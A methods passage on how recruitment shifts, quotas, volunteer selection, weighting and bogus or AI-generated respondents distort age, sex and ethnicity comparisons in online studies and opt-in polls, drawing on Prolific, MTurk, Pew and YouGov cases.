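The simplest approach is to record when each person joined the platform and when they took the study. Prolific now has a permanent "joined between" filter, which uses the platform's records instead of participants' memories. Researchers can also filter by number of previous submissions, but this is less precise. In August 2021 Charalambides advised that requiring at least 20 submissions would roughly restrict a study to people who had joined by mid-July.

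The researcher can then compare newcomers with established members within each demographic group, such as new women with established women of the same age. Comparing all newcomers with all established members would be misleading after the TikTok video, because the newcomers, unlike the established members, were mostly young women. If new and established women of the same age give similar answers, the influx probably did not change the age-adjusted gender gap. If their answers differ, the researcher should report the gap separately for newcomers and established members.

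A single study is often too small to detect a difference between new and established women. In a study of 300 people, with 255 women and three quarters of those women new, the margin of error for that difference is about 14 points, so the 10-point difference in the example above could easily go unnoticed. Arechar and Rand avoided this problem by pooling many studies that used the same questions.

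Repeating a few fixed questions in every study also shows when answers began to change. Returning participants are especially useful because new arrivals can't explain a change in their answers. Arechar and Rand compared workers before and after 16 March and found no meaningful change among those who had entered without restrictions. The returning baseline workers, however, were younger, less reflective and less often white after that date. So even the established part of a sample can shift if different members choose to come back.

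Excluding newcomers to correct the skew replaces one selected group with another. Established participants are also more likely to have seen common experimental tasks before, a drawback Charalambides acknowledged when Prolific introduced its joining-date filter.

### What quotas and representative samples fix

Prolific still doesn't balance a study automatically. Its *How do I choose who takes my study?* warns that a study without filters is open to everyone and that the company can't guarantee the participants' demographics. A researcher who wants balance can choose between two tools.

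A quota sample reserves a set number of places for each group. According to Prolific's *How do I balance my sample within demographics?*, the default is an equal split by sex, and researchers can add other characteristics, up to 75 combinations. A representative sample, available only for the United Kingdom and the United States, uses quotas based on population figures. The standard version has 50 subgroups, which combine five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups. Other versions replace ethnicity with political affiliation or region.

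Both tools prevent a sudden change in sample composition like the one in 2021. They control how many women take part, but not which women. Prolific fills the places in each subgroup mainly on a first-come, first-served basis, so keen newcomers can still take most of the places open to them. In the worked example, an equal split by sex would leave the gender gap at 17.5 points.

Quotas for age and sex together distort the gender gap less. For example, all the newcomers might be under 25, and women under 25 might get one in eight of the women's places. Even if newcomers fill all of those places, women's average approval is 61.25% and the gender gap is 11.25 points, close to the original 10. But young women in the sample approve at 70% and older women at 60%. If young women in the population also approve at 60%, the study reports a false age gap of 10 points among women.

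Quotas do not remove careless participants either. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) repeated 12 older experiments in 13 quota samples of Americans between March and July 2020. The effects were generally in the same direction as before but somewhat smaller, and indirect evidence suggested that more participants were inattentive.

The best test of Prolific's tools after the influx is *Replication* (Tang, Birrell and Lerner, 2022), conducted when the American pool had more than twice as many women as men. Tang and colleagues gave questions about online privacy and security to a gender-balanced sample and a representative sample, each of 800 people, and compared the answers with those of a Pew Research Center probability sample of 4,272. Both Prolific samples were generally close to Pew's on experiences, perceptions and beliefs, but far off on factual knowledge and social media use, probably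 because Prolific users are more technically skilled than the public. Pew had asked its questions in 2019, so some answers may have changed in the meantime. Still, the result matters for studies of judgement, because a test of whether people can spot a false headline is more like a knowledge quiz than an opinion poll.

The representative samples also have limits for comparing age groups. The oldest bracket is 55 and over, so a sample can meet its quota with people in their late fifties and contain hardly anyone over 70. If places are empty after 48 hours, a researcher can release them to people of any age. Prolific cautions that everyone in these samples is a Prolific user.

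Researchers cannot combine a representative sample with the joining-date filter. To compare cohorts, they would have to use a quota sample, which allows additional filters, and run it once for people who joined before a given date and once for those who joined after. *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026) reports over 330,000 participants active within 90 days, so an influx the size of the one in 2021 would now be a smaller part of the platform. It could still dominate a single subgroup, such as women under 25 in one country.

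## Age differences in thinking skills across six recruitment platforms

Quotas can fill a sample with older people, but those people may be unusually able for their age. The study would then underestimate how much thinking skills decline with age. Researchers can look for this error by giving the same tests on several platforms and comparing the age differences. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, using 1,758 Americans tested between April and July 2021, just before the influx of young women to Prolific.

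### The samples and the tests

Three of the six sources were crowdsourcing platforms: MTurk (175 people), Prolific (202) and CloudResearch's MTurk Toolkit (196), which admits only MTurk workers the company has approved. The other three were opt-in panels: Lucid (456), Prime Panels (211) and Qualtrics Panels (518). Everyone had to use a desktop or laptop computer and pass three easy attention checks, such as picking out a photograph of a cat. Cohen and colleagues asked for an even spread of ages, but the crowdsourcing platforms could supply only 55 people aged 70 or over, while the panels supplied 412.

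The participants took four tests. The vocabulary test measured the share of word meanings they knew. In digit-symbol coding, a test of processing speed, they used a key to match symbols to digits as fast as they could, and the score was the number they got right. In the memory test, they had to identify which items they had earlier seen paired. In the sustained attention test, they watched a stream of pictures and had to respond to the common type but not the rare one. The score, d′, measures how well a person tells the two types apart.

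Earlier research suggested that vocabulary would rise with age while speed and memory fell. Attention tends to peak in the early forties, so a straight line fitted to attention scores across all ages should be roughly flat. The table shows the slope of each skill's line as the predicted difference between two people with the same education who are 40 years apart in age.

| Platform | Vocabulary (percentage points) | Digit-symbol coding (symbols) | Memory (percentage points) | Sustained attention (d′) |
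|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | +29 | −12 | −1 (n.s.) | +0.79 |
| CloudResearch Toolkit | +13 | −21 | −5 (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Prolific | +17 | −19 | −10 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Lucid | +26 | −17 | −8 | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| Prime Panels | +17 | −19 | −8 | +0.01 (n.s.) |
| Qualtrics Panels | +25 | −16 | −6 | +0.26 (marginal) |

*n.s. = not significantly different from zero.*

Vocabulary rose and processing speed fell with age on all six platforms, but the size of these differences varied. Digit-symbol scores fell by 0.31 per year of age on MTurk and by 0.52 on CloudResearch's filtered version of the same pool, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). MTurk was also the only platform where attention clearly improved with age.

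Memory declined significantly on four platforms but not on MTurk or the Toolkit, though this difference may be due only to chance. The margin of error around the Toolkit's 5-point decline runs from about zero to 10 points, which includes the estimates from all four platforms with significant declines. A joint test of the three crowdsourcing platforms found no significant difference in memory (p = 0.21), though MTurk and Prolific differed slightly when compared directly (p = 0.04).

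### Old or young, who was unusual on MTurk?

The published figures suggest that speed declines only slightly with age on MTurk mostly because its younger workers were slower than Toolkit members of the same age, rather than because its older workers were exceptionally quick. At age 48, Toolkit members scored about 2 symbols higher than MTurk workers. Extending the two lines from there puts Toolkit members about 7 symbols ahead at age 25 and 3 behind at age 70. The gap in vocabulary is also larger among the young, with Toolkit members about 18 percentage points ahead at 25 and level with MTurk workers at 70. These estimates are rough because they assume straight lines and rely on small samples.

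Cohen and colleagues also suspect that poor performance by young MTurk workers explains at least part of the pattern, because other researchers had found many inattentive participants on the platform. Some careless young workers may have passed this study's attention checks. If so, better screening would have made the measured age decline steeper, even with the same older participants.

### Testing whether two age slopes differ

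To compare crowdsourcing platforms with panels, Cohen and colleagues fitted a regression of this form for each test:

score = a + b × (age − 48) + c × panel + d × (age − 48) × panel + e × years of education

The variable "panel" is 1 for someone from a panel and 0 for someone from a crowdsourcing platform. The age slope is *b* on crowdsourcing platforms and *b* + *d* on panels. The difference in score between the two kinds of platform at age 48 is *c*. The interaction test checks whether *d* differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

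Scores at the same age differed a great deal between platforms. At age 48, panel members scored about 7 symbols lower on digit-symbol coding, 11 points lower on vocabulary and 7 points lower on memory. They may have been less skilled or less motivated, but we can't tell from the study which. Speed takes roughly 15 years to decline by 7 symbols, so a researcher who recruited younger people from Prolific and older people from a panel would badly exaggerate the effect of age.

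The samples differed widely in average score but gave similar age gaps. The slopes of score against age did not differ significantly on any of the four tests. The difference came closest to significance for vocabulary, where scores rose by about 4 points more across a 40-year age range on panels (p = 0.058).

The test could have missed a moderate difference. An average of the digit-symbol slopes, giving more weight to the more precise ones, shows a 40-year decline of about 18 symbols on crowdsourcing platforms and 17 on panels, with a margin of error of about 3 symbols for the difference. The test would miss a true difference of 3 symbols about half the time and one of 4 symbols nearly a quarter of the time. It would rarely miss a difference as large as the one between MTurk and the Toolkit, but both are in the crowdsourced group, so averaging partly hides that difference.

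The same test did find differences between platforms in how personality varied with age. Older people were more open to experience than younger people on crowdsourcing platforms but less open on panels. Extraversion rose with age on crowdsourcing platforms and stayed flat on panels. On all six platforms, older people were more agreeable, less neurotic and more conservative.

Combining all the platforms into one sample also distorts the measured effect of age. Attention rose at least slightly with age on every platform but fell slightly in the combined data. The panel members were more than ten years older on average and scored lower at any given age, so part of the difference between platforms looked like an effect of age. Digit-symbol scores fell by 20 symbols over 40 years in the combined data, a steeper decline than on five of the six platforms. Researchers who merge samples should include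 a term for each platform in the regression.

### Why agreement between platforms is not enough

If two platforms give clearly different age gaps on the same test, at least one of those gaps doesn't match the population's. Agreement between platforms is weaker evidence that a gap is accurate, because all six miss people who are offline or have no interest in surveys. If those people are mostly older and slower, every platform's sample will understate the decline with age by a similar amount.

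To check for a shared error, Cohen and colleagues compared their results with those of thousands of people who had taken the same tests on TestMyBrain, a website where anyone can take cognitive tests and see how they did. Speed declined less steeply with age on MTurk than among these visitors, and more steeply on the Toolkit, Prolific and Prime Panels. The visitors are volunteers too, so the comparison doesn't show that those three platforms exaggerate the decline.

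*Heterogeneous Indicators of Cognitive Performance and Performance Variability Across the Lifespan* (Rutter, Vahia and colleagues, 2020) describes 12,327 people who visited the site in 2017 and 2018. Their average age was 27, only a third were from the United States, and so few were over 70 that the analysis stopped at that age. A 68-year-old who seeks out a website to test their thinking skills may be less typical of their generation than a 22-year-old who does the same. At age 48, the visitors also outscored all six paid samples on vocabulary and memory, as we would expect if they were unusually able or interested.

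The Understanding America Study comes much closer to a population benchmark. It recruits by post from a random sample of American addresses and gives a tablet and an internet connection to people who have none. *Self-administered Web-Based Tests of Executive Functioning and Perceptual Speed* (2022) reports the scores of 6,717 members on a test of how quickly they could find matching figures. Scores fell strongly with age, with a correlation of −0.61 among keyboard users and −0.49 among touch-screen users. The test differs from digit-symbol coding, so these correlations can't show which of the six platforms was nearest the truth. But the study also provides national averages by age, so a researcher could give the same test on Prolific and compare how steeply scores fall with age.

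### Which age group is more strongly selected

Selection is probably stronger among older people, since so few of them join crowdsourcing platforms. The older MTurk workers in *How Do Older Adults Recruited Using MTurk Differ* outscored the national sample on verbal fluency and analogical reasoning. *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults*, which recruited participants through Prolific, found no evidence of an age difference in overall performance on a learning task where older people usually do worse. Its authors suspect that their older participants were a high-performing group.

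Where people take a test may also affect the age gap. Cohen and colleagues note that a laboratory or clinic can remind older people of stereotypes about failing memory and so lower their scores. Testing at home might remove that effect, which would shrink the gap even if the participants were typical. But unfamiliar technology could make older people do worse at home than with a researcher beside them.

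Selection can also be stronger among the young. For example, Cohen and colleagues required participants to have a desktop or laptop computer. In the Understanding America Study, 38% of participants under 35 had only a touch-screen device, compared with 18% of those aged 75 or over. Across all ages, participants with only a touch screen were about half as likely to have a degree as those with both kinds of device. In that panel, the requirement would exclude a larger share of the younger group than of the oldest, and those excluded would be less educated on average.

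Some direct comparisons have found no problem with online samples. *Prioritizing meaning* gave a sentence-memory task to 48 older people from Prolific and 48 from the area around a university in Illinois, and found no significant difference in recognition or recall. With samples of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, and the local people were also volunteers. *Age-Related Slowing in Online Samples* reproduced several standard laboratory findings on MTurk, including that visual and spatial speed declines more steeply with age than verbal speed.

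### What is known about people who decline

Crowdsourcing platforms keep no public record of who saw a task and ignored it. But long-running health studies hold a lot of data on the people they invite, so researchers can compare those who take an online test with those who don't.

In the largest example, *Participation and engagement in online cognitive testing* (Sokołowski, Pani and colleagues, 2024), researchers invited 65,851 people aged 13 and over who had taken part in HUNT4, a general health survey of one region of Norway. Only 5,634 (8.6%) joined the online tests. The rate was 13.5% among people with higher education, 6.8% among those who had stopped at secondary school and 3.7% among those with only primary education. By age, it was highest among people in their sixties (10.9%) and lowest among those aged 80 and over (2.1%).

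The differences by age change only the sample's age composition, but selection by education could distort an age gap. About 54% of the participants had higher education, and Sokołowski and colleagues report that this share was consistent across ages. Since higher education is less common among older Norwegians, the consistent share implies that selection by education was stronger among older participants.

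Other results from HUNT4 suggest the opposite. Teenagers with learning disabilities were less likely to take part than other teenagers, while adults who reported memory problems were slightly more likely to take part than other adults. Some older people may join a study of memory because they worry about their own, and in this cohort those who reported memory problems scored lower on a word-learning test. The effect was small, but it would make older participants look worse.

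British studies have used measures closer to thinking skills. *Health literacy in relation to web-based measurement of cognitive function* (Hagger-Johnson, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses to an invitation sent in 2010 to 2,000 women aged 48 to 85. Of the 768 who returned usable questionnaires, 67% attempted an online reaction-time test. The odds of attempting it fell by 11% with each additional year of age, and women who rated themselves more intelligent were more likely to try, even after adjustment for education. Home internet was much less common among older people in 2010, so the age effect is probably weaker now.

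Data cleaning made the sample further selective. Of the 515 women who attempted the test, 85 gave unusable data, and they were more likely than the others to need help reading medical instructions.

Cai, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2025), in *Online46*, invited 1,776 people aged 77 from a group that researchers have followed since birth in 1946, and 57% consented. Compared with the tenth who had scored lowest on a memory test eight years earlier, everyone else had roughly two to three times the odds of consenting, after adjustment for education. Another 583 members, about a quarter of those still active in the group, were not invited because they had no e-mail address or no internet access.

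Everyone in that study was the same age, so it shows strong selection among older people but not whether selection is weaker among the young. Selection can also make traditional samples of older people understate decline. In *Factors associated with non-participation in the Healthy Cognitive Ageing Project*, the older people in England who agreed to an interview had done better on most earlier cognitive tests than the full group invited.

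### Weighting by the chance of taking part

Researchers who have records of the people who declined can correct some of this error with inverse-probability weighting. They estimate each participant's chance of taking part, usually with a regression on characteristics known for everyone invited, and weight the participant by 1 divided by that chance. Someone with a 5% chance gets a weight of 20 and so represents 20 invited people, 19 of whom did not take part.

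Suppose researchers invite 10,000 older and 10,000 younger people to a digit-symbol test. A fifth of the older people and half of the younger ones have degrees, but graduates make up 54% of participants in both groups, as in HUNT4.

| Group | Invited | Took part | Chance of taking part | Weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, degree | 2,000 | 540 | 27% | 3.7 | 50 |
| Older, no degree | 8,000 | 460 | 5.75% | 17.4 | 40 |
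| Younger, degree | 5,000 | 540 | 10.8% | 9.3 | 70 |
| Younger, no degree | 5,000 | 460 | 9.2% | 10.9 | 60 |

Without weights, the older participants average 45.4 symbols and the younger ones 65.4, a gap of 20. Weighting restores the proportions among those invited and changes the averages to 42 and 65. The true gap is therefore 23 symbols, and selection had reduced the measured gap by 3.

Adding education to a regression, as Cohen and colleagues did, would give 20, the gap between older and younger people with the same education, rather than 23. Both figures are correct, but only the weighted 23 describes the two generations as they are, including any difference in their education.

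The weights work here because the participants in each row are typical of that row. If the older people without degrees who took part were sharper than those who didn't, and averaged 43 instead of 40, the weighted average for older people would be 44.4 and the gap 20.6. Cai and colleagues found that memory predicted consent among people with the same education, which gives reason to expect this. Including an earlier test score in the weights would help, but few studies have one.

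Weights also need to cover every stage at which people drop out. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues used them to make the women who took the test resemble those who had returned the questionnaire. But 67% of the women who returned it had a degree, compared with 27% of the cohort at its start, and the weights did not correct for that earlier loss. *Prevalence of Alzheimer’s disease pathology in the community*, which also uses HUNT4 data, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage and uses the inverse of the result as the weight. For the Norwegian online tests, about 55% of the people invited to HUNT4 took part, and 8.6% of those went on to take the tests. The combined chance was 4.7%, so the average participant would need a weight of about 21.

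Participants who had a very small chance of taking part get very large weights. The 99 participants aged 80 and over in the Norwegian tests would each have to represent about 47 people, so a few odd scores could shift the estimate. Researchers often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. No weight can represent people who had no chance of taking part, such as the 583 whom Cai and colleagues could not invite.

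On MTurk or Prolific, a researcher would have to estimate the chances of taking part from outside data. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* uses weights based on such estimates for UK Biobank, a large volunteer health study. The weights come from comparing the volunteers with census records of people whose age and area made them eligible for an invitation. The comparison covered education, employment, housing, self-rated health and several other characteristics. The same method could correct an online sample for education at each age, but not for skill, which a census does not record.

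## Young adults in opt-in polls and the problem of insincere answers

The errors described so far have come mostly from sincere people who were untypical of their age or sex. Opt-in polls have the further problem that some of the people counted as young adults may not be young, and may not answer any question sincerely.

In December 2023 *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov published a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". *The Economist* called the poll "alarming reading" (Undark, *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, 2024), and the result made international news. YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel.

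The next month, Pew asked 5,140 members of its own panel five of the poll's questions, word for word. Pew recruits this panel by post from a random sample of addresses. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, the same percentage as in every other age group. The two surveys also differed on abortion, which 48% of under-30s in the opt-in poll said should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's.

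Pew would not have chosen the wording of the Holocaust question, because people with no opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they see and "myth" is ambiguous. But respondents in both samples saw the same wording, so the wording alone can't explain the difference between 20% and 3%. Not every age difference disappeared in the better sample. Young adults in Pew's survey were less likely than older adults to say that Israel has the right to exist, which is consistent with other probability surveys.

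### Submarine licences and other implausible answers

Pew already had reason to suspect false answers. In February 2022 it asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a class of nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to 0%, but 12% of under-30s said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else. The sample was only 569 people, according to *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, a lecture Kennedy gave as Pew's director of survey research. If a fifth of them were under 30, the 12% represents about 14 people and has a margin of error of about 6 points.

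Pew Research Center's much larger comparison of opt-in samples with probability panels, described earlier, is stronger evidence. Pew checked 25 of the questions against benchmarks for each demographic group. In the opt-in samples, the average error was 11.2 percentage points for people aged 18 to 29, 7.5 for those aged 30 to 64 and 2.6 for those aged 65 and over. It was 10.8 points for Hispanic adults and 5.8 for white adults. In the probability panels, no group's average error was above 3.8 points.

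Certain combinations of answers make it hard to believe that errors like these come from sincere but unusual people, such as young adults on food stamps who take surveys because they need the money. Only 0.1% of American adults received three or four of the benefits that Pew asked about (food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation), and no demographic group exceeded 0.2%. In the opt-in samples, between 15% and 18% of under-30s claimed at least three. An average of 15% of under-30s and 19% of Hispanic adults in these samples also answered "yes" to ten or more of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% and 2% in the probability panels. Hardly any opt-in respondents aged 65 and over did so.

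Kennedy's figures for military service show the effect on a group gap.

| Share who have served in the military | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | Older minus younger | White | Hispanic | White minus Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 4% | 14% | +10 points | 10% | 4% | +6 points |
| Probability panels | 7% | 17% | +10 points | 12% | 9% | +3 points |
| Opt-in samples | 27% | 17% | −10 points | 16% | 29% | −13 points |

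The probability panels overstated military service by 3 points in both age groups, so they measured the age gap correctly. The opt-in samples overstated military service by 3 points among older people and 23 points among younger people, which reversed the gap. They also overstated a more common characteristic, having a retirement savings account, but by 15 points in both age groups, so their estimate of that age gap was exactly right.

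### Why a false age and a false answer come from the same person

Someone who answers insincerely is likely to give false demographics too, so these findings don't mean that young or Hispanic people lie more in surveys. "Young" and "Hispanic" are the easiest or most profitable false answers, for several reasons that Pew suggests but regards as speculative. Bogus respondents may guess that researchers are looking for these groups and claim to belong to them to avoid being screened out. A person who says "yes" to everything will also say "yes" when asked about Hispanic origin. Pew's respondents picked their year of birth from a menu with recent years at the top, so claiming to be 70 took more scrolling than claiming to be 25.

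Many bogus respondents are people rather than programs. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a test by the researcher Litman and his team. They invited respondents to video interviews if their answers looked automated, and people turned up. Litman found evidence of a global industry that makes money from filling out surveys.

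A few insincere respondents can badly distort the results for a small group. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 respondents are bogus and half of those claim to be Hispanic. If 95 of the 950 sincere respondents are Hispanic, then 25 of the 120 people in the Hispanic group, or 21%, are bogus, compared with 25 of the other 880, or less than 3%. Only 5% of the whole sample is bogus, so its overall averages might look reasonable.

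Post-stratification can't correct for insincere answers because it relies on respondents' stated demographics being true. If the sample has too few Hispanic respondents, bogus respondents who say they are Hispanic get the same extra weight as sincere ones. Kennedy distinguishes this problem from the ordinary case of sincere but unrepresentative respondents, where better statistical models can help.

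### How much contamination it takes

The size of the error follows from a simple mixture. If *b* is the fraction of a group's respondents who are bogus, then

observed share = (1 − *b*) × sincere share + *b* × bogus share

where the two shares are the percentages of sincere and bogus respondents who give a particular answer. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (observed share − sincere share) ÷ (bogus share − sincere share)

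Suppose that 3% of the sincere under-30s in the Holocaust poll agreed with the statement, as in Pew's survey. If every bogus respondent agreed, bogus respondents would have to make up 17 ÷ 97, or about 17.5%, of the under-30s for overall agreement in that group to reach 20%. If only half of them agreed, they would have to make up 17 ÷ 47, or about 36%. The lower figure is close to the share of under-30s who said "yes" to almost everything in Pew's opt-in samples, but those samples came from other surveys, and YouGov's panel may have been better or worse.

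As with the newcomers to Prolific, the error is *b* times the difference between the two shares, so it is largest for answers that sincere people rarely give. If 20% of respondents are bogus and all of them say "yes", a true 3% becomes 22.4%, while a true 70% becomes only 76%. This is consistent with Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents, which explains that opt-in polls can match probability polls on presidential approval among all adults but have produced wrong figures for young adults and for rare behaviours.

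The same formula works for a test of judgement, with average scores in place of shares. Suppose younger and older people both truly judge 75% of headlines correctly, but in the sample, 20% of the "younger" respondents and 5% of the older ones guess at random and score 50%.

younger: 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 50% = 70%

older: 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 50% = 73.75%

If sincere respondents of all ages answered 75% of two-choice questions correctly, but 20% of the younger group and 5% of the older group guessed at random, the younger group would average 70% and the older group 73.75%. The study would show older people to be better judges by 3.75 points. If sincere younger people were in fact better and scored 80%, their group would average 74%, and their real advantage of 5 points would almost vanish. Random guessing shrinks a gap even when it is equally common in both groups. If 20% of each group guessed,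 a true gap of 10 points would become 8.

Bogus respondents don't necessarily lower a score. If four in five of the headlines in a test are true, someone who marks them all as true scores 80%. To tell whether insincere answers raise or lower the scores, a researcher has to work out what an insincere person would score on that test.

### A church revival among young Britons

In Britain, fraudulent answers helped make churchgoing among young adults look more common than it was, and look as if it were rising. In YouGov surveys for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, the share of people aged 18 to 24 who attended church at least monthly apparently rose from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, according to The Week's *The UK's supposed Christian revival*. If the true share had stayed at 4%, the increase could have been produced by bogus respondents making up 12.5% of that age group in the 2024 sample,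 all claiming to go to church.

The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects addresses at random, gave no sign of a revival. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 5% of adults under 35 went to a Christian service at least weekly in 2018, 3% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. Among people aged 70 and over, attendance fell from 14% in 2018 to 9% in 2025, so congregations may look younger because older worshippers have stopped coming.

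In 2026 YouGov re-examined its data, found fraudulent respondents in the groups that the survey had emphasised, and took full responsibility. It estimated that these respondents had moved the main result by a few points, but it couldn't apply all its newer checks to the old data. The survey had quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity. YouGov explains that panels have few genuine members in such groups, and that fraudsters claim to belong to them because they expect to get more surveys and rewards. Quotas are the usual remedy for a composition shift, but they can therefore attract bogus respondents to the groups a researcher is trying to fill.

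The Bible Society withdrew its report but maintained its general thesis, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). NatCen found some support for one of the society's later claims, that young Christians attend church more regularly than older ones. Christians under 35 have been six points more likely than those aged 55 and over to attend monthly since the pandemic, but the difference was seven points before it.

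### Pew's test of three screening methods

Researchers usually try to find bogus respondents and remove them. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of doing this in a survey of 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace. The survey ran in November 2024, just after the presidential election. People who failed a check could still finish the survey, so Mercer could compare the results with and without the people each method would have removed.

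The first method used trap questions about things that practically nobody has done. Of the respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Others said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920 or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. Mercer classified as bogus anyone who said "yes" to at least one of the four questions, which removed 18% of the sample.

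CloudResearch's automated prescreening system, Sentry, removed far more people. It screens respondents using a few questions before the survey starts and technical information such as their device and location. Nearly half the sample failed at least one check, most often because of a poor written answer.

For the third method, Pew asked respondents for their name and address and looked for them in a commercial file of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give their details, and 73% of those had a matching record, so the method kept 36% of the sample.

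Nobody knows which respondents were bogus, so Mercer measured three signs of bogus answering. The first was saying "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. The second was giving a written answer that was irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently composed by AI. The third was an order effect, meaning how much more often people chose an answer when it came first in the list than when the order was reversed.

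| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| "Yes" to 10 or more questions, all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, aged 18–29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| The same, Hispanic | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| Problematic written answers, all adults | 12% | 7% | 5% | almost unchanged |
| Average order effect, all adults | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
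| The same, aged 18–29 | 11 points | 4 points | 6 points | 15 points |
| The same, aged 65+ | 3 points | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |

Trap questions and prescreening both helped. The fall in "yes" answers is weaker evidence for the trap questions, because they identify people by their "yes" answers to implausible questions. Order effects are a more independent test, and they fell by roughly half. They were still larger among young adults than among people over 65, so some insincere answers probably remained in the younger group.

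Voter-file matching made the data worse because sincere people were more likely to refuse to give their name and address. Among respondents who refused, 3% said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. People usually refused out of concern for privacy, but some bogus respondents had no such concern and gave details that matched a real voter, though not necessarily their own. Requiring a match didn't help, since 12% of matched respondents also said "yes" to ten or more questions. The method would also exclude sincere people who aren't registered to vote.

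On an immigration question, the gap between young adults and the whole sample varied with the order of the two answers. When "They should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" came first, 42% of under-30s and 43% of all adults chose it, a gap of 1 point. When it came second, 27% of under-30s and 34% of all adults chose it, a gap of 7 points.

Removing bogus respondents can also expose an error that their answers had offset. Without screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, close to the actual result, a 2-point Trump lead. All three screening methods moved the estimate towards Harris, by up to 7 points. Among voters under 30, a 2-point Trump lead became a Harris lead of 3 points after the trap questions and 6 after prescreening. Mercer infers that the sincere respondents included too many Harris supporters and that bogus respondents had disproportionately claimed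 to have voted for Trump.

When Pew asked opt-in respondents about the 2020 election, those who said "yes" to ten or more questions claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points, perhaps because they were naming the winner. These answers were far from random, so a researcher can't assume that the bogus share in the mixture formula is 50%.

### When a check removes sincere people

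Checks remove people from some groups more often than others. In Mercer's survey, trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than white respondents, and men 9 points more often than women. The gaps for prescreening were similar, at 19 and 6 points. Prescreening also flagged people with no more than a high-school education 13 points more often than college graduates, while trap questions flagged graduates 11 points more often than people with some college education.

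A fair check can exclude more of one age group than another, because one group may contain more bogus respondents. In the headline test above, 20% of the younger respondents and 5% of the older ones were bogus. A check that caught 80% of bogus respondents and wrongly removed 4% of sincere ones in each group would exclude 19.2% of the younger group and 7.8% of the older group. If the sincere people it removed were typical, the false gap would shrink from 3.75 points to about 1.

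A check for insincere answers can distort results when it removes sincere people who would have scored differently from those who stay. Suppose both age groups consist only of sincere people. In each group, 80% are careful and score 80%, while 20% are hurried and score 55%, so both groups average 75%. If a check removes half of the hurried people from one group and none from the other, the first group's average rises to 77.2%, creating a gap of 2.2 points. A screening quiz that tests skill rather than sincerity would create a larger gap in the same way.

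How often real people fail checks designed to detect AI depends on the check. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a series of these checks to 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16% of them failed some of the checks. Without this comparison group, the researchers could have taken failures on a difficult check as evidence that many online respondents were AI.

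Exclusion rates alone can't show whether a group has more bogus respondents or its sincere members find the check harder. In each group they plan to compare, researchers can test the check on people whose identity they have verified. They can also report the gap between groups before and after exclusions. If the gap changes sign, as the vote margin among under-30s did in Mercer's survey, the result depends on which respondents the researchers exclude.

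### Answers written by AI

Bogus respondents can use chatbots to write fluent answers, and sincere participants use them too. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer from programs that complete a whole survey when someone gives them the link. They consider it much harder for a program to also join a panel and stay in it undetected, which nobody had demonstrated. Estimates of how common AI answers are vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

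Zhang and colleagues looked for programs that complete whole surveys. They picked the five checks that best separated people from AI agents, and 2.4% of people tested in person failed at least one. Online, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 10.8% on Connect, 19.6% on Qualtrics Panels and 41% in a sample from MTurk. Most platforms supplied only about 100 people, so the MTurk figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text.

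A study funded by Prolific found lower rates, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The flagged answers were so poor that the lead author, a Prolific employee, attributed them to old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not examine its detection tool. Zhang and colleagues, who published their materials, also found a low rate on Prolific, which makes that part of the result easier to accept.

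AI help with individual answers is probably more common. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in total and found that the share giving AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, describe a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is an upper limit for AI help that involves copying or pasting, since people also do both for other reasons.

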